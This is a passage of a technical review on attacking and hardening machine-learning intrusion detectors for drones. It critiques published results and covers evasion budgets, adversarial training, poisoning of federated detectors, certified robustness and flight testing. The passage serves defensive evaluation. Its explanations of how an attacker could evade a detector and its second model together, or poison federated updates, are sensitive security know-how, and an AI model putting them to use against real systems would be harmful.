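Every detector lost more than half of its detection rate in its worst test. The table only weakly supports the conclusions of Aboelmagd and colleagues that deep models hold up better than shallow ones and that query attacks do more damage than transfer attacks. The random forest had only five trees, each with at most two levels of splits. The other shallow model, the support vector machine, lost 60 points in its worst test, less than the LSTM's 68. ZOO was clearly the most damaging method only against the feedforward and convolutional networks.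 Against the other three detectors, it did about as much damage as C&W, which needs no queries.

An attacker who can choose among the methods may do better than the result for any single method suggests. The four tests of the feedforward network missed 23.3%, 19.2%, 10.2% and 52.5% of evasive samples. These add up to 105%, so if the tests used the same samples and the misses barely overlapped, nearly every sample could evade the detector by at least one method. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the detector would still catch 47.5% of the samples. Aboelmagd and colleagues do not report the combined detection rate.

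The attacker's data and the defender's data both came from the DJI Tello EDU, and two researchers worked on both datasets. An attacker could realistically own the same consumer drone as the target, but the study does not test whether evasion prepared on one drone model would work against a detector built for another. It also does not explain how substitute models trained on a dataset with 53 features produced inputs for detectors trained on one with 65.

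The low detection rates are also hard to interpret. In the paper's equations, each evasive sample starts as a sample of normal flight. If the equations are taken literally, the samples would contain no intrusion, and a detector would be right to label them normal. The equations may just be loosely written, since the text describes evasion as leaving the underlying attack intact. But the false alarm rates also changed. The convolutional network's was 9.9% without evasion, 39.5% in the C&W test and 0.2% in the ZOO test. Altering only attacked samples cannot affect how a fixed detector labels normal ones, so the normal samples, the threshold or the model must have differed between tests.

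Even if the rates are right, they apply to samples, not whole attacks. If the random forest catches 9% of evasive samples, each independently of the others, it will raise at least one alarm in 85% of attacks lasting 20 samples, or ten seconds at two samples a second. But if an alteration that works on one sample usually works on the next, most attacks will go undetected. An evaluator therefore has to report how many complete attacks escaped detection.

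### What a budget of 0.5 allows

Aboelmagd and colleagues normalised the features, so a budget of 0.5 allows a change of half a standard deviation, and the fast gradient methods can change every feature by that much at once. Aboelmagd and colleagues consider this small enough to stay within the normal range of the drone's data. That may be true of each value separately, but the combined change is much larger. Over 65 features, the straight-line distance between the original sample and the altered one is

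0.5 × √65 ≈ 4 standard deviations.

If 0.5 were instead the limit on that total distance, an attacker who spread the change evenly across the features could move each one by only 0.06 standard deviations. The paper's equations for the query attacks do not specify which limit applies, although one allows changes eight times as large as the other.

The permitted change to the telemetry can even be larger than the deviation the intrusion causes. In their demonstration, Richeson and colleagues moved the drone off course by 10 units on its position grid, or about a foot. If reported positions had a standard deviation of 30 units, the attacker could alter them by 15 units. The evasive telemetry could then report the drone's true position. This would fool the detector, but only by showing the operator that the drone was off course.

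Many of the 65 features are also not free for an attacker to change. In the Tello testbed, with the attacker on the Wi-Fi link and the detector on the ground, the limits would be roughly these:

| Feature | What the attacker can do | What can go wrong if each value changes separately |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and tilt | Rewrite them in the status message | The speed no longer matches the change in position |
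| Battery level | Rewrite it in the status message | The battery appears to recharge in flight |
| Kalman residuals (differences between predicted and measured values) | Change the values that go into the calculation | The residual no longer equals the difference |
| Hardware addresses | Imitate another device's address | The new number matches no device |
| Frame number | Add frames, but not renumber them, because the capture software counts them | Frames appear out of order |

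A simple rule that compares the reported speed with the change in position could catch some of these errors without machine learning. Suppose a drone reports positions of 100 and then 120 centimetres, half a second apart, and a speed of 40 centimetres a second. If an attacker adds 15 centimetres to the second position and takes 10 centimetres a second off the speed, each value looks ordinary on its own. But the positions now imply a speed of 70 centimetres a second, while the drone reports 30.

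### Do the constraints make evasion harder?

Researchers can respect such constraints by sorting the features into groups before the test. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) sorts network traffic features into three groups: those the attacker may change directly, those that are recalculated because they depend on the changed features, and those that stay fixed.

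Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured what difference this makes, using ordinary network traffic instead of drone data. The attacker could alter 42 of 82 features, chosen because they depend at least partly on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. Zaro checked eight formulas that hold in all unaltered records, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. On average, a formula failed in 74% to 93% of altered records, depending on the attack method and budget.

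Most of the evasive records were therefore impossible, but correcting them hardly weakened the attack. At a budget of 0.5, a convolutional network caught 18.7% of evasive records before the correction and 20.7% after it. A transformer, a network that weighs all features against one another, caught 66.7% before and 65.6% after. Impossible records alone are thus not enough reason to dismiss a test's result. But the eight formulas are easy to satisfy, and Zaro notes that even a corrected record may not match any real sequence of packets. Flight imposes stricter constraints, since an altered speed has to agree with position and tilt over many samples.

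A test overstates the risk when it counts changes that no attacker could make. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), altering features directly gives systematically higher success rates than an attacker could achieve with real traffic. A test can also understate the risk by ruling out changes that are easy in practice. For example, an attacker might wait for a windy day, when tilts that would otherwise be unusual are normal. The wind could change many readings by far more than half a standard deviation, with no effort from the attacker.

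Tests that alter recorded data also omit the drone's response to the attack. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) used simulated flights and found false satellite positions that made most missions fail while detectors did little better than chance.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers have argued for years about whether gradient-based tests resemble real attacks. In 2019, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguished between altering a list of features and altering the real object behind it, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. An attacker who alters the real object can make only certain changes, and the result must still work as an attack, look plausible and get past any filters ahead of the model. Each change can also have side effects on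 other features. Pierazzi and colleagues still evaded an Android malware detector and a hardened version of it with working apps, each generated in a few minutes on average. Realistic evasion was therefore possible, at least for software, which is much easier to edit than a drone's flight.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that attackers do this in practice. They found no case in a public database of AI incidents. They also examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most were simply unlike the training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with few queries, the winning team needed 320 and relied only on its members' expertise.

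This evidence could easily leave out the most successful evasions. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and a detector that an attacker has completely fooled would give a wrong answer with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) still consider gradient attacks impractical against network detectors, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and because the features constrain one another. But they use such attacks in their tests as a worst case, reasoning that a detector that withstands an attacker with full access should be even more useful against a realistic one.

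That is a good reason to run worst-case tests, but only if they find the worst case, and gradient methods often don't. At a budget of 0.2, Zaro's convolutional network caught 97.0% of evasive records made with its own gradient but only 90.9% of those made by querying it, although the second test had a different mix of intrusions. In the Tello studies, Richeson and colleagues used full access and a budget of 0.5 to reduce an LSTM's accuracy to about 76%. Aboelmagd and colleagues reduced another LSTM's accuracy to 66.0% with the same nominal budget and only queries, so the first study probably did not find the strongest attack.

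Failed attacks don't prove that a detector is robust, because a better attack may exist. Proving robustness requires an exact search, which checks whether any permitted change would bring a sample below the alarm threshold. Zaro ran this search on two tree-based detectors. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that a random forest would catch at least 99.8% of the tested attack records, whatever method the attacker used. The guarantee covers only changes to the 42 permitted features within that budget.

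Whether attackers compute gradients therefore matters less than what they can change and what they can observe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient with random trials. None of these papers documents an attacker evading a learned drone detector outside a test, so the likelihood of such attacks is unknown. An evaluator can still learn something from each kind of test:

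| Test | If the detector does well | If it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Generous limits, exact search | No attacker within those limits can do much better | A real attacker may or may not be able to make the changes |
| Generous limits, a selection of attacks | Those attacks failed, but others may work | A real attacker may or may not be able to make the changes |
| Real signals or valid messages | Those attacks failed, but others may work | An attacker with the same access can exploit the weakness |

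For the last kind of test, Khanfor and colleagues suggest varying the timing, making controlled changes to message contents and replaying messages with slight alterations, all within the protocol's rules and without access to the detector's internals. The evaluator should also record the time, equipment and expertise that each attack required. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and that query counts leave out human effort.

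### Resisting evasion and recognising new intrusions

Zaro also tested whether a detector that resists evasion is good at recognising new types of intrusion. For each of six types, such as denial of service or password guessing, Zaro retrained the detectors without it and then measured how much of it they caught. The alarm threshold allowed about 1% false alarms throughout:

| Detector | Familiar intrusions | Strongest evasion tried, budget up to 0.2 | Strongest evasion tried, budget 0.5 | New intrusion types, average |
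|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The two tree-based detectors resisted evasion equally well, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many of the new intrusions. Its score at a budget of 0.5 was near-perfect, compared with 9% in the Tello study. The data and the forests differed, and Zaro suggests, but did not test, that many of the trees' decisions used features the attacker could not change. The budgets are not equivalent either. Zaro applied the budget to logarithms, so 0.5 multiplies a typical feature by about five, which Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

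All four detectors caught a distributed denial-of-service flood they had not trained on, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. Port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services, were much harder to detect. XGBoost caught only 10% of them when they were left out of training, even though its AUC for them was 0.949. The random forest's result depended heavily on which records were in its training sample. It caught 81% to 85% of new port scans in two training runs and only 23% to 26% in the other three, so a developer who trained it once could have reported either result.

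## Hardening the detector and attacking it again

A developer whose detector is easy to evade can retrain it on evasive samples, combine it with other models, add a second model that looks for crafted inputs, or build it so that its robustness is mathematically guaranteed. Each of these changes the detector, so evasive samples made for the old version are a poor test of the new one. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a better test, but research on drone detectors rarely includes one.

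### Adversarial training

In the standard form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2018, adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that minimise

average over samples of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training sample, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the perturbation budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximization searches for the change to each sample that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered samples. Training alternates between the two steps and generates new evasive samples each time because the model has changed.

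Finding the true maximum is usually too slow, so developers approximate it with an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls the sample back if it goes over the budget. The difference matters when the model's output bends. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at an attack probability of 0.5 or more, and the attacker may change a reading of 0.50 by up to 0.10:

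| Altered reading | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

FGSM jumps straight to 0.60, where the detector still raises an alarm. PGD moves in steps of 0.02 and reaches the gap at 0.54, where the detector raises no alarm. If the developer trains only on FGSM samples, the training data includes many samples at 0.60 but none at 0.54, so the detector can score well against FGSM while the gap remains.

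The budget limits the protection in the same way, because training with changes of up to 0.05 does not train the model to handle a change of 0.10. The altered samples also start from recorded flights, so they provide no training data on drones absent from those recordings.

Adversarial training doesn't increase the computation needed to run the detector, but it slows down training. With ten PGD steps per update, training takes about 11 times as long. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary data, so a paper should report accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial data.

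### Adding generated data

In 2024, Asif, Rahman and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, combined adversarial training with artificial data. Their detector is an autoencoder that reads 21 flight values and looks for GPS spoofing and jamming in the UAV Attack Dataset. They identified its weak points, meaning samples with a reconstruction error close to or above the alarm threshold, and used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce more data. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the artificial samples more realistic. Asif and colleagues then retrained the autoencoder on the real and generated data, and finally added evasive samples to its training. They report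 these average detection rates:

| Detector | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 26% | 63% |
| With GAN data | 68% | 99% |
| With GAN data and evasive samples | 94% | 99% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, and here it did much less. At a budget of 0.5, the fully hardened detector was 69% accurate under FGSM and 99.3% accurate under PGD.

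The 99.3% is also too high for a worst case. Asif and colleagues scaled every value to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move every value of every sample to exactly 0.5. Normal and attacked samples then become identical. A detector that sees only the altered values must give them all the same label, so its worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the share of the larger class. Unless more than 99% of the test samples belonged to one class, the PGD attack was too weak or the scoring used information that a detector in flight would not have. The second is possible because the paper's algorithm compares the autoencoder's output with the original readings instead of the altered ones.

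The test may also have contained few attacks. On ordinary GPS spoofing, the original detector had an accuracy of 94.76% and a false alarm rate of 5.23%. The figures were 98.45% and 1.54% with GAN data, and 99.57% and 0.42% with evasive samples as well. Each pair adds up to 99.99%. The sum would be about 100% if all the samples were normal, because every error would then be a false alarm. In a mixed test, the pairs would add up this way only if the false alarm rate matched the share of missed attacks all three times.

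If nearly all the samples were normal, the rise from 26% to 94% would mainly mean fewer false alarms on altered normal flights, not more detected attacks. The FGSM formula also fits this reading. It raises the loss, which for an autoencoder is the reconstruction error, so the altered samples would look more suspicious. An attacker trying to hide spoofing needs to lower that error. Confirming or ruling out this reading would require knowing how many attacked samples each detector caught, which Asif and colleagues do not report.

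They also describe the hardened detector as the most stable when they altered its inputs, but their figures show that its error rose more than the original detector's. The hardened detector's error rose by 0.0050, from 0.0024 to 0.0074, while the original's rose by 0.0025, from 0.0113 to 0.0138.

One of the autoencoder's inputs is the clock time in microseconds, and the paper's analysis lists it among the most important features for attacked samples. The live data has one normal flight and one attacked flight, so the clock time could be enough to tell them apart. A GAN trained on the same data can reproduce that shortcut, and the data contains no information about how another airframe would fly.

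In *Robust Attacks Detection Model for Internet of Flying Things*, Gaber, Ali and colleagues (2025) also combined GAN data with adversarial training, for networks of connected drones. They tested four classical models on drone data from ECU-IoFT and ordinary network traffic from CICIDS2018. The evasion methods were FGSM, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. A random forest was the most accurate, at up to 96.5%.

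A random forest has no useful gradient, so all three methods need a substitute model or an estimated gradient to attack it. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) faces the same problem. It reports that boosted trees hardened with FGSM reached 95.3% accuracy on ordinary data and 94.5% on evasive data. If the evasive samples were made using another model, the 94.5% measures robustness to transfer attacks. An attacker who queries the trees directly, or searches them as Zaro did, might do much better.

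### Combining models and data sources

Richeson and colleagues changed the detector's design instead of its training data. Their ensemble passes each sample through a transformer and then an LSTM, and raises an alarm if the result is a poor reconstruction of the input. It trains only on normal flights. These are its accuracies on combined network and flight data, beside those of four ordinary classifiers:

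| Detector | No evasion | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 65.2% | 64.9% | – |
| Feedforward network | 91.4% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 86.0% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 98.9% | 87.0% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Ensemble | 94.5% | 93.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

The ensemble's accuracy fell by about four points at most, while the transformer's fell by nearly 23. But on ordinary data, the ensemble made five times as many errors as the transformer (5.5% against 1.1%). If an evaluator cares only about accuracy and uses the BIM results, the ensemble is more accurate overall once evasion tests make up about a quarter of the total.

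Its alarm threshold may explain some of the ordinary errors. Richeson and colleagues set it at the median error plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the errors. If the errors on normal flights followed a bell curve, about 2% of normal samples would exceed that threshold. At two samples a second, that would cause a false alarm about every 23 seconds.

It is also unclear whether the ensemble resisted evasion because it combined models. The transformer and LSTM in the comparison learned from labelled attacks, while the ensemble learned only from normal flight. A single transformer autoencoder might have resisted evasion equally well, and without that test, the benefit of combining models cannot be separated from the benefit of anomaly detection.

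The attack may also have suited the classifiers better. The paper's FGSM and BIM equations use the loss on a sample's label, but the ensemble does not use labels. To evade it, an attacker would need to lower its reconstruction error, and the paper describes no attack designed to do that. Aboelmagd and colleagues later ran black-box tests on the same data but did not include the ensemble.

Combining network and flight data brought a smaller gain, raising the ensemble's accuracy under C&W from 87.8% with either source alone to 91.4%. In principle, two sources should help most when the attacker can alter only one, for example by changing packets without access to the onboard sensors. The evasion equations don't include this limit, so an evaluator would have to test this case separately.

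All these results come from 20 recordings of one drone model, the Tello, under one type of intrusion and a budget fixed at 0.5. Richeson and colleagues do not report the ensemble's running time, which matters for an onboard detector.

### Looking for crafted inputs

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a second model to recognise evasion. In *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, Panda and Guo (2025) first trained a detector on Hassler and colleagues' Tello data, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then trained a GAN to disguise attacked samples as normal ones. With every value scaled from 0 to 1, the disguised samples evaded the detector about 80% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.03, and nearly always at 0.04.

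The real changes may have exceeded the budget, because the paper describes its 35-step attack in two conflicting ways. The algorithm keeps the total change within the budget, but the equation limits only each step, which would let the changes add up to many times the budget.

To catch these samples, Panda and Guo used a conditional variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses a sample into one fixed code. A variational one produces a bell curve of plausible codes and rebuilds the sample from random draws. "Conditional" means that the model also receives a class label, such as normal or replay. It can then estimate how likely a sample x is, given the label c, from several drawn codes z:

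p(x | c) ≈ average of [ p(x | z, c) × p(z) / q(z | x, c) ].

The first term is the probability of the sample given the code, and the second is how common the code is in general. Dividing by q, the probability of drawing that code for this sample, corrects for the encoder drawing codes that fit the sample more often. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the result, so unlikely samples score higher. A likelihood of 0.02 gives a score of 3.9, and one of 0.0001 gives 9.2.

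Panda and Guo wanted this score to separate evasion from data that is merely unfamiliar, and it did so with an AUC of about 0.99. They made the unfamiliar data by adding random noise to attacked samples, so it contains no new drones and no normal flights. The noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.1 on each of the 30 values, which moves a sample a typical distance of 0.55 or more. An evasive sample with a total budget of 0.04 moves at most 0.22. The model may therefore have learned little more than how to tell large changes from small ones.

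Suppose a new drone makes a normal flight. It tilts more than the Tello at the same speed, and its packets have different lengths, so the second model will probably assign the readings a low probability. It may classify them as crafted, which would be a false alarm, or as unfamiliar, which leaves the operator to decide what that means. The published test does not show which to expect. A useful test would include normal, attacked and evasive flights from a held-out drone, with a separate score for each type.

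Another difficulty is that the score depends on a label, and nobody knows a sample's true class in flight. The only label available comes from the detector that the attacker has just fooled. Panda and Guo do not explain which label the model would use. Calculating the score for every possible label would avoid the problem, but it would multiply the computation, which already grows with the number of codes drawn per sample.

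They also did not attack the second model. An attacker who knows about it can try to fool both models together:

| Invented example | Attack probability (alarm at 0.5) | Unlikelihood score (alarm at 10) | Alarm? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Undisguised attack | 0.90 | 6 | Yes |
| Evasion aimed at the detector | 0.20 | 14 | Yes |
| Evasion aimed at both | 0.45 | 9 | No |

The attacker finds samples in the bottom row by minimising the attack probability plus a multiple of the unlikelihood score, trying different multiples until a sample triggers neither alarm. The second model helps only if such samples are rare or no longer serve the attacker's purpose.

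### Poisoned training data

Evasion targets a finished detector, but an attacker may also tamper with its training. This is a particular risk in federated learning, where each drone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server that combines them. Khanfor and colleagues note that poisoned data can also enter during system updates and shift the alarm threshold.

*Securing UAV Swarms with Vision Transformers* (Batur Şahin, 2026) describes CM-BRF-ViT, a federated detector that checks each contribution. The server compares the outputs of each drone's model with the shared model's outputs on a trusted set of normal samples. It gives less weight to models whose outputs differ and ignores the most extreme ones. When four of ten participants were hostile, accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 72.4% for trimmed averaging, which discards extreme values, and 45.2% for plain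 averaging.

The 89.6% accuracy partly reflects the high share of attacks in the test set. In the results for the same dataset, 14,409 of 18,326 samples are attacks, so a program that always raised an alarm would be 79% accurate. With that mix, the hardened detector could have missed up to 13% of attacks, or raised false alarms on up to 49% of normal samples.

The hostile participants either swapped labels or added noise to their contributions, and did not try to pass the check. Because the trusted set contains only normal flights, an attacker could train a model that labels all of them correctly but also labels one kind of spoofing as normal. Backdoor attacks, which use a hidden trigger, work similarly, and *Cert-SSB* (2025) reports that advanced ones still easily bypass existing defences. The check could also penalise an honest participant with an unusual drone, since its model may differ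 from the rest for good reasons.

### Certified robustness

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's label. One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing. For each sample, the detector makes many copies, adds random noise to them, labels them all and gives the most common label as its answer. If that label has a probability p of more than one half under the noise, the answer stays the same for every change with a total length of up to

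R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The detector has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower bound. With 200 copies, σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the results look like this:

| Copies with the most common label | Lower bound on p | Guaranteed radius R |
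|---:|---:|---|
| 200 | 96.6% | 0.456 |
| 180 | about 81% | about 0.22 |
| 110 | about 44% | None: the detector abstains |

It works because a small change to the sample only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If nearly all of them had the same label before, most still will.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied this to ordinary network traffic, using two 8-billion-parameter language models as detectors. Li added noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, and not to those that depend on the other end of the connection. The score is certified accuracy, the share of samples that get both a correct label and a large enough radius, with abstentions counted as failures.

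Smoothing did little for models with ordinary training. At a radius of 0.05, their certified accuracy on two datasets ranged from 14% to 57%. After further training on noisy copies, it rose to between 68% and 100%. Li's choice of which features received noise mattered less. On one dataset, a model trained and run with noise on every feature had a certified accuracy of 99%, compared with 82% for a version with noise only on selected features. The first model's guarantee also covered more kinds of change.

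The radius must be at least 0.05 × √14, or 0.187, to cover an attacker who can change each of 14 features by 0.05. On the dataset with 14 such features, 69% of samples met this standard with one model and 55% with the other. The tests of Tello detectors in the previous section used a budget of 0.5, which would require a radius of 1.87 for the same 14 features. That radius is too large to prove with 200 copies, even with four times as much noise, so smoothing would offer no guarantee at that budget, assuming comparable scaling.

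The certificate can also exclude changes that are easy to make. Some features are flags set to 0 or 1, and an attacker can switch them at will. Switching one is a change of 1, far beyond the largest radius of 0.456. Li takes the fact that no flag can flip within the radius as a sign that the certificate is cautious, but a real attacker does not have to stay within the radius. A drone's flight mode or message type would raise the same problem. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses more realistic changes to traffic, including padding, delays and inserted packets.

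Certification is slow because the detector has to label 220 copies of each sample, 20 to choose the label and 200 to estimate its probability. Li needed one to two hours on a powerful graphics card to certify about 160 samples at three noise levels, or roughly 8 to 15 seconds per certificate. A small network would be much faster, but certifying every report from a drone that sends two per second would still require running the network 440 times per second.

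Certificates of this kind do not cover a move to a new drone. They guarantee only that slight changes to a sample will not change its label, and a new drone's flights differ from the old ones by more than slight changes. A developer can compute certificates for the new drone's samples, but these show only that the labels are stable, not that they are right. For example, a detector that labels every sample normal would get the largest possible radius for each one while missing every attack.

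Even the training recipe did not carry over between Li's datasets. The recipe that worked on two of them gave certified accuracies of only 4% and 10% on a third, which came from internet-connected devices. Doubling the number of noisy training copies raised these to 76% and 69%, but lowered one model's score on an earlier dataset from 76% to 61%. A team with a new drone should therefore expect to tune the defence again and check the result on labelled attacks from that drone.

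### A retest procedure

An adaptive attack has to target whatever the defence relies on:

| Defence | What an attacker who knows of it would try |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Other methods, more steps, several starting points and larger budgets |
| Ensemble with a reconstruction score | Lowering the score of the whole chain of models |
| Second model for crafted inputs | Minimising both models' scores together |
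| Check on federated contributions | Behaving normally on the trusted data and poisoning one intrusion type |
| Randomised smoothing | Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies, or changing features outside the certificate |

The retest starts when the developer has finished hardening the detector:

1. **Freeze the whole system.** This includes the features, thresholds and any second model. If the developer changes one of them later, the results no longer apply.

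2. **Prepare new attacks against the frozen version.** The old evasive samples are useful only for checking that known weaknesses have not come back.

3. **Hold out families of attack methods.** FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the gradient under the same kind of limit, so training on one and testing on another is a weak test. A developer who trains on those three could hold out C&W, the boundary attack and ZOO. If the results lead to further changes, those methods are no longer held out.

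4. **Vary the budget.** The tester should start at zero and go well beyond the budget used in training. Once the attacker can turn any attacked sample into a typical normal one, the detection rate should fall to the false alarm rate or below. If it stays high, the attack is not working properly.

5. **Strengthen the attack until it stops improving.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and an attacker with full access at least as well as one without. If not, the tester should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the detector.

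6. **Give the defence to people who did not build it.** They should know exactly how it works and have a fixed amount of time to break it. The report should include what they tried and how long each successful attack took to develop.

7. **Count the best attack on each sample.** The tester should count a sample as missed if any of the methods evades the detector, and report the resulting detection rate for each budget, together with the detection and false alarm rates on ordinary flights before and after hardening.

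8. **Repeat the test on a held-out platform.** The tester should run it after adapting the detector to that drone, with the same physical limits on the attacker, because the adaptation can undo the hardening.

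## Testing in flight and setting the alarm threshold

Most of the scores discussed so far come from recorded telemetry. The tester feeds these recordings, sometimes altered, to the detector and counts the alarms. Altering a recording doesn't change how the drone flew, but in a closed-loop test, altered readings change the flight, which in turn changes later readings. The tester can therefore measure how far an attack moves the drone before the alarm sounds.

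### What a recording leaves out

Suppose a detector compares two estimates of a drone's speed ten times a second and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 metres a second. In normal flight, the difference averages 0.05 metres a second and stays below 0.1. An attack that adds a steady error of 0.3 metres a second never triggers the alarm. The attack looks harmless in a replay test because the recorded drone stays on its original path. In flight, the controller would respond to the error and the drone would drift 0.3 metres every second, or 90 metres in five minutes.

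Feedback can also help the defender. A drone that has drifted 90 metres may be above higher ground, where its distance sensor readings no longer match its map. Replay leaves out this clue too, so a replay score can be too low as well as too high. *SLEIGHT* (Asif, Veksler and colleagues, 2026) reported closed-loop tests in which drone detectors, including ones that also check controller signals, mostly raised no alarm while flights drifted by metres.

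Replaying recorded flights works well for counting false alarms. A detector that only monitors doesn't affect a normal flight, so it raises the same alarms on the recording as it would have in the air. The recording and the real flight would diverge only once the drone responded to an alarm.

A detector can catch more slow errors by adding up small differences over time. A common method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total S and updates it with each new difference r:

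S = max(0, previous S + |r| − δ).

The allowance δ is a little larger than the usual size of r, so S stays near zero in normal flight. In the speed example, with an allowance of 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 1, the steady error of 0.3 adds 0.2 to S per sample, and the alarm sounds after six samples, or 0.6 seconds. An error just under 0.1 would still go undetected and could move the drone 30 metres in five minutes. With the single-sample test, a steady error of up to about 0.4 always goes undetected and could move the drone 120 metres in the same time.

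*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar advantage in a water-treatment testbed. At the same false-alarm rate, tests that accumulate differences limited the damage from undetected attacks better than single-sample tests did. In one experiment, the researchers falsified a water-level sensor to make a tank overflow. The accumulating test could prevent a spill with a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one an hour to one every 13 hours.

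### The test ladder

Teams usually start with cheap, safe tests and add real equipment in stages. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes four: software in the loop, hardware in the loop, controlled real-world tests and tests in the field. For an intrusion detector, replay comes before all of them:

| Stage | What it adds | What it cannot show |
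|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded flights | Real sensor noise and many hours of normal flying | How altered readings change the flight |
| Software in the loop (real flight software, simulated drone) | Feedback, including attacks too dangerous to try in the air | Anything the simulator omits, such as vibration |
| Hardware in the loop (real flight computers, simulated flight) | Processing delays, overload and faulty connections | Real air and real sensor errors |
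| Tethered or shielded flight | Real motors, sensors and radio signals | Long routes, high speeds and most weather |
| Open flight | Real missions in real weather | The most dangerous attacks, and rare events |

Software-in-the-loop simulation allows far more tests than a team could fly. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,160 simulated tests of a search-and-rescue drone's software in 248 hours. They varied the timing of commands, the wind and the quality of the GPS signal, and found eight genuine faults. They tried to reproduce six of these faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four reappeared. The other two tests had different outcomes because the real drone's geofence (a virtual boundary) and failsafe did not behave as they had in simulation.

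Simulators omit many of the effects that cause false alarms. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) reports that its virtual sensors do not fully reproduce temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference, that its weather model lacks complete gusts and turbulence, and that its tests did not cover motor-controller delays or voltage drops. A detector trained on normal flight in such a simulator may raise a false alarm in a real gust.

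In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulator feeds artificial sensor readings to the computers that will fly on the drone. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), for example, uses a serial cable to connect the onboard computer to a PC that simulates the aircraft. Such tests can expose late messages or an overloaded processor, which matters because *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) attributes part of the gap between simulation and reality to failures where software and hardware components meet. But the physics is still a model, so Urbina and colleagues regard these tests as similar to pure simulation.

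Shielded tests add real radio signals without affecting anyone outside. A cheaper variant leaves the drone on the ground and uses a cable instead of an antenna. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) propose this cabled test as the next step for a spoofing detector they have tested only in simulation. It would test real receivers, but not the drone's movement. A tethered drone does move, but the tether pulls on the airframe and changes how it tilts.

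*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) points out that real-world tests usually come late because they need the complete system. They also offer few chances to test attacks. Transmitting false satellite signals outdoors is illegal in most countries without special permission, since it could mislead other aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists the difficulty of validating classifiers in real flight among the main obstacles to using machine learning against stealthy spoofing.

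Urbina and colleagues rate real operating data as the best source for measuring false alarms and the worst for measuring the effects of attacks, and simulation as the reverse. A team should therefore measure false alarms on real flights and test most attacks in simulation, then repeat a few of those attacks on real equipment to check the simulator.

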